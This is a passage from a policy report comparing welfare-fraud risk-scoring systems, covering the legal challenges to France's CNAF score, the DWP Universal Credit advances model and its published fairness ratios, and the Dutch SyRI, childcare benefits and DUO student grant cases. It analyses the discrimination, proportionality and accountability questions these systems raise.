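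Their argument about automation relies on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. The Court held that calculating such a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it when dealing with the person. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a human makes the final decision.

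CNAF answers that the score is not a decision. It says that inspectors do not see the score and leave many high-scoring files unchecked, and that only an administrative act can count as a decision. It also argues that a check merely requires people to answer an inspector's requests. The applicants reply that "decision" has its own meaning in EU law, and that inspectors receive the files in order of score even if they cannot see the scores. They add that an inspector can visit the home and question neighbours. They also argue that CNAF could hardly claim to need the score if it had no significant effect on who gets checked.

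Inspectors check nearly all of the top 1%, which supports the applicants' case, at least for those households. The ethics working group itself warned that a court could treat the process as automated if it found the score decisive. CNAF has a better case further down the list, where inspectors skip many files.

Even if Article 22 applies, the score could still be lawful, because French law permits some automated administrative decisions. The applicants say this exception does not cover CNAF's score because it is a preparatory step and not an administrative decision. They therefore need the court to treat the score as a decision under EU law but not under French administrative law. The court could do so because the two systems define the term separately, but this makes the argument more delicate.

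Proportionality concerns whether the benefits of the scoring justify the intrusion into privacy. CNAF defends the system as a way of fighting fraud and making checks more effective. The applicants answer that the model looks for overpayments, most of which need not involve intent, and that this weaker aim cannot justify analysing so much personal data. They suggest that staff could identify serious fraud schemes themselves, or that CNAF could choose files at random. CNAF itself says that these checks look for errors in declarations, not fraud, which supports the applicants' account of the model's purpose. The new model weakens another part of their case, because it no longer uses the website visits and emails they criticised in earlier versions.

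### Direct and indirect discrimination

A French law of 27 May 2008 prohibits discrimination based on grounds including sex, family situation, origin, disability and particular vulnerability due to a person's economic situation. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than others in a comparable situation because of one of these grounds. The EU Court of Justice also treats the use of a criterion inseparable from such a ground as direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means.

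The applicants claim that the model discriminates directly because it raises the scores of people who, for example, receive RSA or have a child over 19. CNAF replies that it needs these facts to calculate benefits. The applicants accept that use but object to using the facts to choose whom to investigate. The distinction is sound because an additional check can disadvantage someone in a way that calculating their entitlement does not.

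The applicants' examples vary in strength. In the 2014 version of the model, becoming separated, divorced or widowed had an odds ratio of 1.85, which came close to targeting single parents. The 2026 model has no such feature. The applicants also object to a feature about maintenance payments, but its odds ratio is 1.9 both for households that declare receiving maintenance and for those that declare receiving none, so it seems to identify people who have to fill in the quarterly form rather than separated parents. The objection about economic situation is stronger, because CNAF acknowledges that several features reflect it and calls this unavoidable.

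The burden of proof could decide the indirect discrimination claim. Under the 2008 law, applicants must present facts that suggest discrimination, and the defendant must then justify its practice. CNAF argues that this rule does not apply because no identified victim has brought the case. The applicants cite EU judgments, including *Feryn* (2008), that let associations rely on the rule without naming a victim. According to the minutes of CNAF's own ethics working group, it is up to CNAF to show that its models do not discriminate.

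The Défenseur des droits, France's independent rights ombudsperson, gave the court an opinion on 3 October 2025. It found the applicants' evidence sufficient to create a presumption of indirect discrimination. It said that managing public money soundly and fighting fraud were legitimate aims, but concluded that CNAF had not shown that checking protected groups more often was a necessary and appropriate way to achieve them. It also rejected CNAF's claim that a check has no significant effect, because checks cause worry, intrude on private life and can stigmatise people.

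The lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, and La Quadrature du Net both overstate this opinion. He writes that the ombudsperson found no proof of a legitimate aim, although the passage he quotes calls the aims legitimate. La Quadrature du Net says the opinion confirmed the discrimination, but the ombudsperson concluded only that CNAF had failed to show there was no discrimination. That narrower finding may be enough if the burden of proof is on CNAF.

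CNAF says it has too few staff to check everyone, so it uses the model to direct them to the highest-risk files. It dismissed its own statistical study as unreliable or not significant. The applicants replied that the study covered all claimants in 2024 and so had no sampling error. They also argue that the state cannot use the complexity of its own rules to justify investigating the people who struggle with them. Prefilled declarations lend this argument some support, because they let the state prevent some errors without investigating anyone.

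There is still little evidence that the model is necessary. CNAF reported that in 2025 tests, the new model was better than the old one at selecting files that met the target and found a higher average overpayment per file. That comparison does not show how much either model improves on a simpler method. CNAF plans to compare the new model's results with random selection and with choosing the households that receive the most money. If the model performs only slightly better than these methods, its unequal effects will be much harder to justify.

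### A case about a model that has changed

The challenged refusal dates from when CNAF used the 2018 model. CNAF had kept that model's code secret, arguing that disclosure could help people commit fraud, so the applicants had to rely on versions from 2010 and 2014. CNAF published the new model's code on 15 January 2026, but in a brief five days later it still defended keeping the disputed code secret. The ombudsperson considered that the court could not expect the applicants to supply details of a model they could not obtain.

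In Sweden, the data protection authority closed its case once the agency withdrew its model. But in France, if the court finds the original refusal lawful, it can still consider whether later changes have made the system unlawful. In their filing of 30 January 2026, the applicants therefore asked the court, as a last resort, to end use of the new model with effect from 1 January 2026.

The coalition had also proposed questions for the EU Court of Justice, in case the Conseil d'État doubted its argument on the burden of proof. They concern whether the shift in that burden covers sex discrimination in social security, and whether associations can rely on it when they don't represent a direct victim. In Solidaires' *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF*, a January 2026 statement, the coalition urged a referral and expected a hearing that spring. It is unclear whether the Conseil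 d'État has since ruled or referred any questions.

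## The United Kingdom's Universal Credit advances model: measured disparities judged acceptable

DWP, the British benefits department, uses a model to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. CNAF dismissed its own study of who scores highest as unreliable, but DWP published figures showing that its model selects some groups far more often than others, and then kept using it.

New claimants have to wait for their first payment, and an advance lets them receive up to the full expected amount early. They repay the advance through deductions from later payments, normally over up to 24 months and without interest, as a minister explained in UK Parliament's *House of Commons written question 27326* (2026). In 2024-25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

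Advances attract fraud because DWP pays them quickly, before it has checked everything in the claim. DWP used to require a face-to-face appointment first, but later let people apply online. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) cites National Audit Office figures of about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, in roughly the first year and a half of online requests. DWP responded with several new controls, including the model, which it has used since May 2022 (National Audit Office, *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error*, 2025).

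### From a request to a caseworker

The model learned from the outcomes of past advance requests and estimates the probability that each new one is fraudulent. If a request scores above the threshold, DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker has reviewed the request. Age is the only legally protected characteristic among the model's inputs, and DWP includes it because it can affect the amount of the advance.

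The caseworker sees neither the score nor whether the model flagged the request. DWP also mixes in requests that the model rated as low risk. This is a good safeguard, since a caseworker who knew the model had flagged a request might look harder for a reason to refuse it.

A flagged claimant has to find and send in more evidence. If the caseworker approves the request for an advance, the median delay is one day; requests not stopped by a fraud control are typically paid the same day. If the caseworker refuses the request, the claimant can appeal or ask again. DWP decides separately whether the claimant is entitled to Universal Credit.

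DWP has softened a related practice by no longer routinely suspending whole Universal Credit claims that its AI flags. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that Neil Couling, a senior official, attributed the change to feedback from claimants and elected representatives. In Big Issue, Michael Clarke of the charity Turn2us welcomed the change but remained worried about the pressure on claimants to respond quickly to investigators. People waiting for an advance face similar pressure, because they don't get the money until the review is over.

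DWP counts a flag as correct whenever the caseworker refuses the request. A genuine claimant who can't produce the right document would therefore appear in the statistics as a fraudster. Review outcomes also go back into the model, so if one group has more trouble producing documents, the model could learn to treat that group as riskier.

### Three times better than random selection

DWP's fairness assessment for April 2024 to March 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that flagged requests turned out to be fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample. The sample combined randomly chosen low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions".

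If that phrase meant half of each, the result would be impossible, because no model could look more than twice as good as the sample. Even if caseworkers refused 20% of the flagged requests and none of the others, they would still refuse 10% of a half-and-half sample. For the figure to make sense, DWP must have sampled the same fraction of low-risk requests as of high-risk ones, so that the sample resembled requests in general.

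DWP doesn't publish the share of flags that were correct, but its other figures suggest an upper limit. It estimates that fraud and error made up between nothing and £60 million of the £800 million paid in advances, or at most 7.5%. If fraudulent advances are of average size and caseworkers refuse only fraudulent requests, no more than 2.9 × 7.5%, or about 22%, of the flags were correct.

This is a rough calculation, and DWP is unsure how much fraud there is. Sir Peter Schofield, its most senior civil servant, told the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee in December 2025 that DWP had no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure the share of fraudulent requests. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) quotes his letter.

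### What the fairness assessments found

DWP first analysed the model's fairness in February 2024 and did not publish the results, arguing that publishing them would make the model less effective against fraud. In its annual report, DWP said only that the results raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination". The Public Law Project, a legal charity, later obtained the 11-page analysis through a freedom of information request. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

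In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, said it was still concerned about the effect on protected groups and vulnerable people. It recommended that DWP share its results. DWP briefed the members privately in June and published the new assessment, covering 2024-25, in July.

The assessment compares groups on the share of requests flagged, which tests for statistical parity, and on the share of flags that were correct, which tests for predictive parity. It divides each group's result by that of the group with the most requests and calls the ratio "notable" if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

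The last column of the table adds the ratio for the false positive share, the measure Amsterdam chose. DWP did not publish this ratio, so it is calculated here on the assumption that 20% of the flags in each comparison group were correct.

| Group | Compared with | Share flagged | Share of flags correct | False positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 |
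| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.1 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.1 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 59 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

The ratio of 49 for the oldest group needs caution because that group made only 0.1% of the requests. People of that age can get Universal Credit only through a partner or after moving from tax credits, an older benefit. The ratio does show that the model flags few people overall, because even if it flagged everyone aged 66 and over, it flagged at most about 2% of those aged 35 to 44.

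DWP considers a result good if the two published ratios are "consistent", meaning that they point in the same direction. A group may be flagged more often if its flags are also correct more often. By this test the model did well for people under 35, couples and people who reported an illness. It did badly for people over 44, and DWP conceded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

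The model flags couples slightly less often than single people, but its flags against couples are correct only about a quarter as often. Under its test, DWP calls this result good because both ratios are below 1. Yet if 20% of the flags against single claimants were correct, the model would be wrong about 80 of every 100 single claimants it selected and about 95 of every 100 couples. Couples would then face about the same risk of a wrong flag as single people, although the model found only a fifth as much fraud among them.

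For non-UK nationals, by contrast, DWP's test is stricter than predictive parity. Flags against them were correct about as often as flags against UK nationals, which would have satisfied the Swedish agency's second step. DWP still treated the result as a reason to retrain, because the model had flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often without being right about them more often.

DWP also says consistent ratios suggest the model flags a group in line with the amount of fraud among its requests. Neither ratio can establish this, because both leave out fraud in requests the model did not flag. The random sample includes such requests, but DWP did not break it down by group.

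### Eight characteristics without data

British equality law protects nine characteristics, but DWP could test only age. It asks claimants about the others in an optional questionnaire and analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people answer. Fewer than 70% of the people the model flagged did, so DWP has no results for race, sex, disability or the other five characteristics, and it could not check combinations such as older women.

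It says its figures on couples and illness cannot be used as measures of marriage and disability. Two people can claim together without being married, and an illness may not meet the legal definition of a disability. Nationality is not a protected characteristic in itself, although it may be relevant to a claim of race discrimination.

The 70% rule is a sensible precaution against misleading results, but it lets DWP keep running the model without knowing how it treats most protected groups. DWP could find out by surveying a sample of flagged claimants or matching its records with other official data, though it would need to decide that the answer was worth the cost and the intrusion. Amnesty International therefore went too far when it told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

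### Why DWP kept the model

DWP concluded that it was "reasonable and proportionate" to continue using the model. It argued that its duty to protect public money rules out paying every request unchecked, and that checking everyone would delay help for all the people who need it. It said the model lets it check a small number of requests and finds about three times as much fraud as random selection would. It also argued that people flagged wrongly lose little, because a person reviews the evidence and most wait only a day longer. DWP promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

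It adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. If someone invents a 60-year-old claimant, the request is counted in that age group, so a high rate of fraud in a group's requests does not necessarily mean that its real members are dishonest. This is a fair warning about how to read the table, but it makes the burden harder to justify to a real 60-year-old, who comes under suspicion because fraudsters have pretended to be that age.

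The claim that the harm is small is better supported than the Swedish agency's claim that wrong selection disadvantages nobody, because DWP measured the delay. But the median does not show how long the delay lasted for the half of approved claimants who waited longest, and it excludes genuine claimants whom caseworkers refused. The National Audit Office pointed to the work of finding evidence, which falls disproportionately on the groups that the model flags too often. Someone who asks for an advance may also have no other money for food or rent that day.

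The benefit is smaller than DWP's description suggests. The assessment says the model helped to more than halve advances fraud. In his December 2025 letter, Schofield put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that caseworkers refused. The National Audit Office puts the savings at £4.4 million, or about £1.5 million a year. DWP's estimate of all fraud on advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021-22 to £0–60 million in 2024-25. These ranges overlap so much that the true fall could have been large or nonexistent. Schofield also credited most of the prevention to other controls.

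If random checks on the same number of requests would have found about a third as much fraud as the model did, they would have saved about £0.5 million a year. By that estimate, DWP gains roughly £1 million a year by using the model rather than random checks, which would flag every group at about the same rate. The model may also deter some fraudsters, but DWP has not measured this. DWP also does not know what the model costs, because it cannot separate that from its other spending on data analysis. For comparison, Universal Credit overpayments totalled £6.4 billion in 2024-25, according to the National Audit Office.

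Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the low savings raise questions about whether the model is proportionate. Her objection is strong because DWP's case depends on the benefit outweighing the burden, and DWP has published neither the model's cost nor the number of people wrongly flagged. DWP's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, also says little about which alternatives DWP considered, stating only that other fraud controls complement the model.

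The disparities in the table pose different kinds of problem. The model overestimates the risk for people over 44, and better training could help both them and DWP. Its flags are correct more often for people under 25 than for the comparison group. A more accurate model might still flag honest young people more often than others, and somebody would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

### Who had the authority to accept them

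DWP made this decision about its own model. The transparency record lists the head of DWP's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, which also runs the model, as the senior responsible owner. The published assessment is written in the name of "the Department" and does not name a minister who approved it or specify how large a disparity would be too large. DWP uses limits of 0.80 and 1.25 to decide which results are notable, but it kept using the model despite a ratio of 2.80.

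The outside bodies had less power than this. The National Audit Office examined value for money and reported that DWP was flagging older people and non-UK nationals too often. It also called machine learning a valuable tool and encouraged DWP to keep testing new approaches. The Public Accounts Committee could ask for results and question officials. Its chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, said the case showed why departments should be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning.

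DWP published the transparency record in December 2025 but withheld the answers to 17 of its questions, saying they could help criminals. People who are refused information under freedom of information law can complain to a regulator. Selman pointed out that no such complaint is possible over these records, so departments risk "marking their own homework".

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, examined the role of nationality and closed its inquiry on 6 August 2026 without further action. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP showed IMA staff information, some of it classified, which assured them that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage.

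The IMA's conclusion is hard to reconcile with DWP's own finding that the model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. As in Rotterdam, other features can act as proxies for origin. The conclusion could still be right if the disparity mainly affects people from outside the EU, or if only refusals count as a disadvantage, but the IMA's published summary contains no figures that would settle this.

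DWP had planned to describe the retraining in an assessment of the model's effectiveness. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and released on 3 September, is about that assessment.

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked DWP how many claims its AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. DWP replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. That wording is narrow enough to leave out the advances model, which sends requests to a caseworker for review.

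DWP is now testing AI for a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, which checks existing Universal Credit claims. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP says staff will make all the decisions. Between August 2022 and March 2025, the programme reviewed 1.15 million claims, chosen using simpler rules and some random selection. In 2024-25 it found errors in 20% of the claims it reviewed, compared with 24% in DWP's random sample for its national statistics. DWP says the figures are not directly comparable because the reviews look for larger errors, while the random sample counts any error above 10p.

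A better way of choosing claims could therefore spare many people a pointless review. But DWP defends the advances model largely on the grounds that the delay lasts one day, and these reviews are more demanding, because claimants have to send evidence and attend an interview about money they already live on.

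## Three Dutch national systems before courts and inquiries: SyRI, childcare benefits and student grants

DWP decided that its model's disparities were acceptable, and no outside body overruled it. Three Dutch national systems came before bodies with more power. A court struck down the law behind SyRI, which linked government databases to find possible fraudsters. A regulator fined the finance minister over the use of nationality in childcare benefits, and parliament held two inquiries into the wider scandal. Auditors later used national statistics to measure how a student grants profile had affected people of different origins.

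### How SyRI worked

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "risk indication system") to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The practice began before the law that governed it. In a project that began in 2005, officials checked the living situation of social assistance recipients in 65 municipalities by comparing their records with water companies' consumption figures.

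The law on SyRI took effect in 2014. The judgment of 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes the procedure:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to run a project.
2. A data agency linked their files under pseudonyms.
3. A risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for less probable ones. A total above the threshold was a potential hit.
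4. Analysts at the labour inspectorate then saw who the people were, removed apparent mistakes and made the final selection. The minister sent a risk report on each person selected to the bodies that had asked.

One warning sign was someone receiving social assistance as a single person but healthcare allowance as part of a married couple. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. A risk report could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person it concerned.

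### A legitimate aim without a fair balance

A coalition of civil society groups sued the state, and the trade union FNV joined them. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. A state may interfere with this right for certain purposes, including the country's economic wellbeing, but the law must strike a fair balance between that purpose and the intrusion.

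The court accepted SyRI's purpose of combating fraud. The state put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion. The claimants did not contest these sums, but they argued that SyRI projects had produced no results. The court replied that a state need not prove in advance that such an instrument works.

The court found that the law did not strike a fair balance between preventing fraud and protecting privacy. The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but the court could not check this because the state had kept the model and its risk indicators secret. The court also could not see how the inspectorate had validated them. A person named in a risk report would therefore have had great difficulty contesting it. The court also objected that no independent body checked before each project whether officials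 needed all the data they planned to link. The steering group that advised on projects consisted of agencies with their own interest in finding fraud.

The state had argued that people would change their behaviour if they knew the warning signs. The court left some room for this argument. It refused to order the state to give the claimants the model, and it said that other legal safeguards might compensate for secrecy. An agency could perhaps meet the test by letting an independent body examine a model that the public cannot see. The court also did not reject risk profiles in general. It distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which officials had compared a limited set of data using objective criteria.

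### What the court left undecided

The claimants also argued that SyRI was discriminatory. The state confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The claimants said that closer checks there would seem to confirm the districts' bad reputation, which is the selective labels problem applied to whole neighbourhoods.

The court held that using SyRI only in such districts did not always breach Article 8. It saw a risk that the system would make biased connections based on low social status or an immigrant background. But it could not assess whether the safeguards removed that risk, because it had no insight into the model. It counted this uncertainty against the law but did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

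The court also left the GDPR claims undecided. It held that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life even if no investigation follows, which is similar to the French applicants' argument against CNAF. But it did not rule on whether producing the report was an automated decision.

The government did not appeal. The judgment removed the legal basis for SyRI but did not settle the dispute over its objective. A better-documented system could have searched the same poor neighbourhoods for the same purpose, and the court would then have had to decide whether that was acceptable.

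### Nationality in the childcare benefits model

Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for registered childcare, and about 583,000 households receive it. Toeslagen, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority, paid the money in advance and checked entitlement later. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains that this made the system vulnerable to abuse. Political pressure to fight fraud grew from 2011, and grew further after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

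Toeslagen used a risk model for childcare and rent benefits from April 2013 to November 2019. Its stated purpose was to protect applicants from mistakes and to prevent misuse, according to a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022). The model was trained on correct and incorrect applications, which produced a scorecard that gave points for dozens of indicators. Each month it scored new applications and changes to existing ones. In principle, staff reviewed every childcare application with a score above 0.8, and then the highest-scoring ones below it. Payment waited until the review was finished, and staff could not see which indicators had raised a score.

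One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. On the scorecard of May 2018, the two answers differed by nine points. The regulator could document the indicator's use from March 2016 to October 2018, while the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. The tax authority removed it because retraining showed it no longer helped to predict errors. The authority thought public information and a better application form had led to fewer incorrect applications.

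The regulator concluded that the indicator was discriminatory. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were in comparable situations, but the model gave non-Dutch applicants higher scores, which made a manual check more likely. Under Dutch law, a foreigner's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, so nationality alone does not determine eligibility. The regulator suggested an alternative indicator that would have grouped Dutch nationals with EU nationals registered with a Dutch municipality and other foreigners with a valid residence permit. Because this less intrusive option existed, the tax authority had no objective justification for the one it used.

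That makes the indicator a fairly clear misspecification, since it treated lawful non-Dutch residents as riskier although the law gave them the same right. The regulator did not have to decide the harder case, in which nationality helps to predict errors and no better indicator exists. It also did not find racial discrimination, because it had no proof that Toeslagen meant to distinguish people by race or ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that using nationality would have that effect.

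Officials repeatedly pointed out that nationality alone could never lead to a check. That is true of almost any indicator in a score that adds up many of them, and nine points can still push someone over the threshold. The junior minister went further, arguing in the letter that a person who had scored differently on one indicator would probably still have been in the highest-risk group, because the people the model selected differed from other recipients on many indicators. Group averages cannot show this. Testing it would require changing one trait and scoring the same people again, as journalists did with Rotterdam's model.

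The letter also highlighted an indicator called "age of citizen service number", which the designers had included to estimate how long someone had been in the Netherlands. It would differ between a long-settled resident and a recent immigrant of the same age, so removing nationality did not by itself remove information about origin.

From 2014 to 2019, staff reviewed about 79,000 people selected by the model. Single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them compared with all recipients. The analysis did not examine how many of the people reviewed had made a mistake.

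### A small defect and a full repayment

A review could be disastrous for a parent because Toeslagen applied the rules strictly until the end of 2019. Staff could stop and reclaim the parent's childcare benefit if certain information was missing or if the parent had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid.

In an invented example, a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state pays €10,000 in benefit and the parents owe the other €2,000, but they pay only €1,800. The missing €200 is 1.7% of the total cost.

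| Rule | Amount reclaimed |
|---|---|
| Proportional: reclaim 1.7% of the benefit | €167 |
| All or nothing: reclaim the whole benefit | €10,000 |

Under the strict rule, the same mistake costs 60 times as much. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years before abandoning it in October 2019. It later acknowledged that it had kept to this reading for too long.

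### Separating the model from the law and the officials

The model mainly affected who was reviewed. If it made a non-Dutch parent twice as likely to be reviewed as a Dutch parent with the same small defect, it doubled that parent's expected loss. The recovery rule multiplied the loss by 60 for both parents. Choosing parents at random would have spread the harm more evenly, but each family caught with a small defect would still have owed €10,000. Under a proportional rule, a parent whom the model had selected unfairly would have had a payment delayed and owed €167. The delay alone could be serious for a family that had to pay a childcare centre every month.

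Officials caused further harm, much of it without using the model. From 2013 an anti-fraud team called CAF investigated organised fraud, often by looking at a childcare agency and the parents who used it. It acted on tip-offs from the police, municipal health services and other parts of the tax authority. The National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that Toeslagen had been disproportionately harsh. Officials also refused payment plans to parents they judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence, so some had to repay large sums at once.

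Staff also looked up applicants' nationality directly. In 2014, after a fraud signal, they retrieved data on 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The regulator found this discriminatory as well and called it extremely improper, because it singled out one nationality without a very weighty reason. Between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019, staff ran 213 database queries in response to fraud signals, and all of them retrieved nationality. Some of these queries will have come after the model dropped its nationality indicator.

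The model and the investigations overlapped. In the 2022 letter, the government admitted that the risk score had also gone to a team that assessed signs of fraud and helped to start CAF investigations, contrary to what it had told parliament four months earlier. Toeslagen had also used the score to select addresses for projects of the steering group that advised on SyRI. So a score designed to select applications for checking could add to the suspicion against a person in a fraud investigation. The letter did not establish how many victims of the scandal the model had selected, but the junior minister promised to compare the victims with the people it had selected.

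In November 2021 the regulator fined the finance minister on the basis of its findings (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). Computable reported that the fine was €2.75 million.

### The parliamentary reports of 2020 and 2024

Parliament could examine matters outside the regulator's remit, including its own part in making the law. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. It concluded that the treatment of parents had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority and successive ministers. It also blamed parliament for passing a law that left too little room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding the law's harsh application. The government resigned in January 2021.

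A second committee looked more widely at anti-fraud policy and public services. Its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), found that government, parliament and the courts had all failed to protect people and warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

These findings suggest that the way the recovery rule calculated repayments explains the scandal better than an algorithm does. The rule was not a programming error. Officials applied it deliberately, and judges who heard parents' objections upheld it. Before 2019, both would have told a developer who asked that the law required it. The parliamentary reports could criticise that interpretation as unjust, which an audit of the model could not have done.

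### Compensation, and a new problem of classification

The state has since had to decide who counts as a victim. The budget for compensation and other help is heading towards €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. That is about 4,400 times the regulator's fine. Thousands of objections are still open, and Sandra Palmen, the junior minister responsible, hopes to finish by the end of 2027.

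By September 2026 the government had completed nearly all its full assessments of parents' cases, as it reported in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Payments for additional damage were slower. One foundation was handling about 300 applications a month but needed to handle at least 675 to meet the deadline, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

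The compensation scheme has also produced false positives. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each received €30,000 or more, for a total of at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the ministry will not reclaim the money, an understandable choice after a scandal about ruthless recovery. But NRC also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings and that the extra cases had delayed help for real victims, so the lenient threshold harmed some of the people it was supposed to help.

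The courts are still deciding who can claim. On 25 November 2026 the Hague District Court held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected mother (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). According to *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026), the court reasoned that the state could have foreseen that years of reclaiming the benefit would harm the children. The interim judgment concerns one family, and its effect on other children is not yet clear. On 3 December three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

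### Student grants: three criteria and a home visit

The student finance agency, Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. The difference was about €2,000 a year, so some students registered at another address while still living at home. In 2011 a junior minister estimated that this cost the state tens of millions of euros a year, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

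DUO chose whom to check with a profile that officials had written by hand. It used three criteria, and none of them recorded origin:

- Students in vocational education scored higher than students at universities.
- Younger students scored higher than older ones.
- Students who lived close to their parents scored higher than those who lived far away.

An 18-year-old in vocational education who had moved a few streets away would therefore score higher than an older university student in another city. Investigators then decided which of the selected students to check, sometimes with a home visit. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that they treated living with a brother or an aunt as a possible warning sign, although the law allowed it.

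The distance criterion has an obvious logic, because a student who registers near the family home can easily go on living there. But distance is also a proxy for migration background. Students with a migration background tend to live closer to their parents, according to national statistics office figures cited in Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted*. The designers' assumptions were enough to create a disparity, even though the profile had no training data that could carry over bias from earlier investigations, as could happen in Rotterdam.

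### From lawyers' files to national statistics

The first public evidence came in 2023, when journalists approached 70 lawyers who had defended students against DUO. Of these, 32 supplied information on 376 court cases, and in 367 cases (98%) the student had a migration background. DUO lost about one case in four, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023).

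The alarming 98% figure could not measure the bias, because it covered only students who went to court with the help of these lawyers and did not show how many students of each background DUO had checked. A single lawsuit revealed even less about the system. One student persuaded a judge that he did not have to repay the €10,000 that DUO demanded. But DUO never answered his lawyer's request for its risk profile, according to DutchNews.nl's *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023).

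The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped the use of the algorithm and commissioned an investigation from the accounting firm PwC. DUO asked Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that advises on the use of algorithms, for a second one. PwC concluded that the checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. PwC had no records of students' origin, so it had to rely on surnames and the make-up of neighbourhoods. Algorithm Audit declined to draw a conclusion about discrimination until it had better data. Parliament received both reports on 1 March 2024, and the government apologised the same day.

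In May, the statistics office supplied better data, with totals on the migration background of more than 300,000 students between 2014 and 2022. The office can match student records with its population data and return only the counts for each group, so neither DUO nor the auditors learn any individual's origin. Algorithm Audit reported in *DUO CUB bias analysis indirect discrimination* that both the checking process as a whole and the risk profile on its own had been biased against students with a non-European migration background.

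Investigators' choices seem to have added to the profile's effect. Students of non-European descent received more home visits than others even when their risk score was low, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The next example uses invented numbers to show how such data can separate the effect of the profile from that of investigators' choices.

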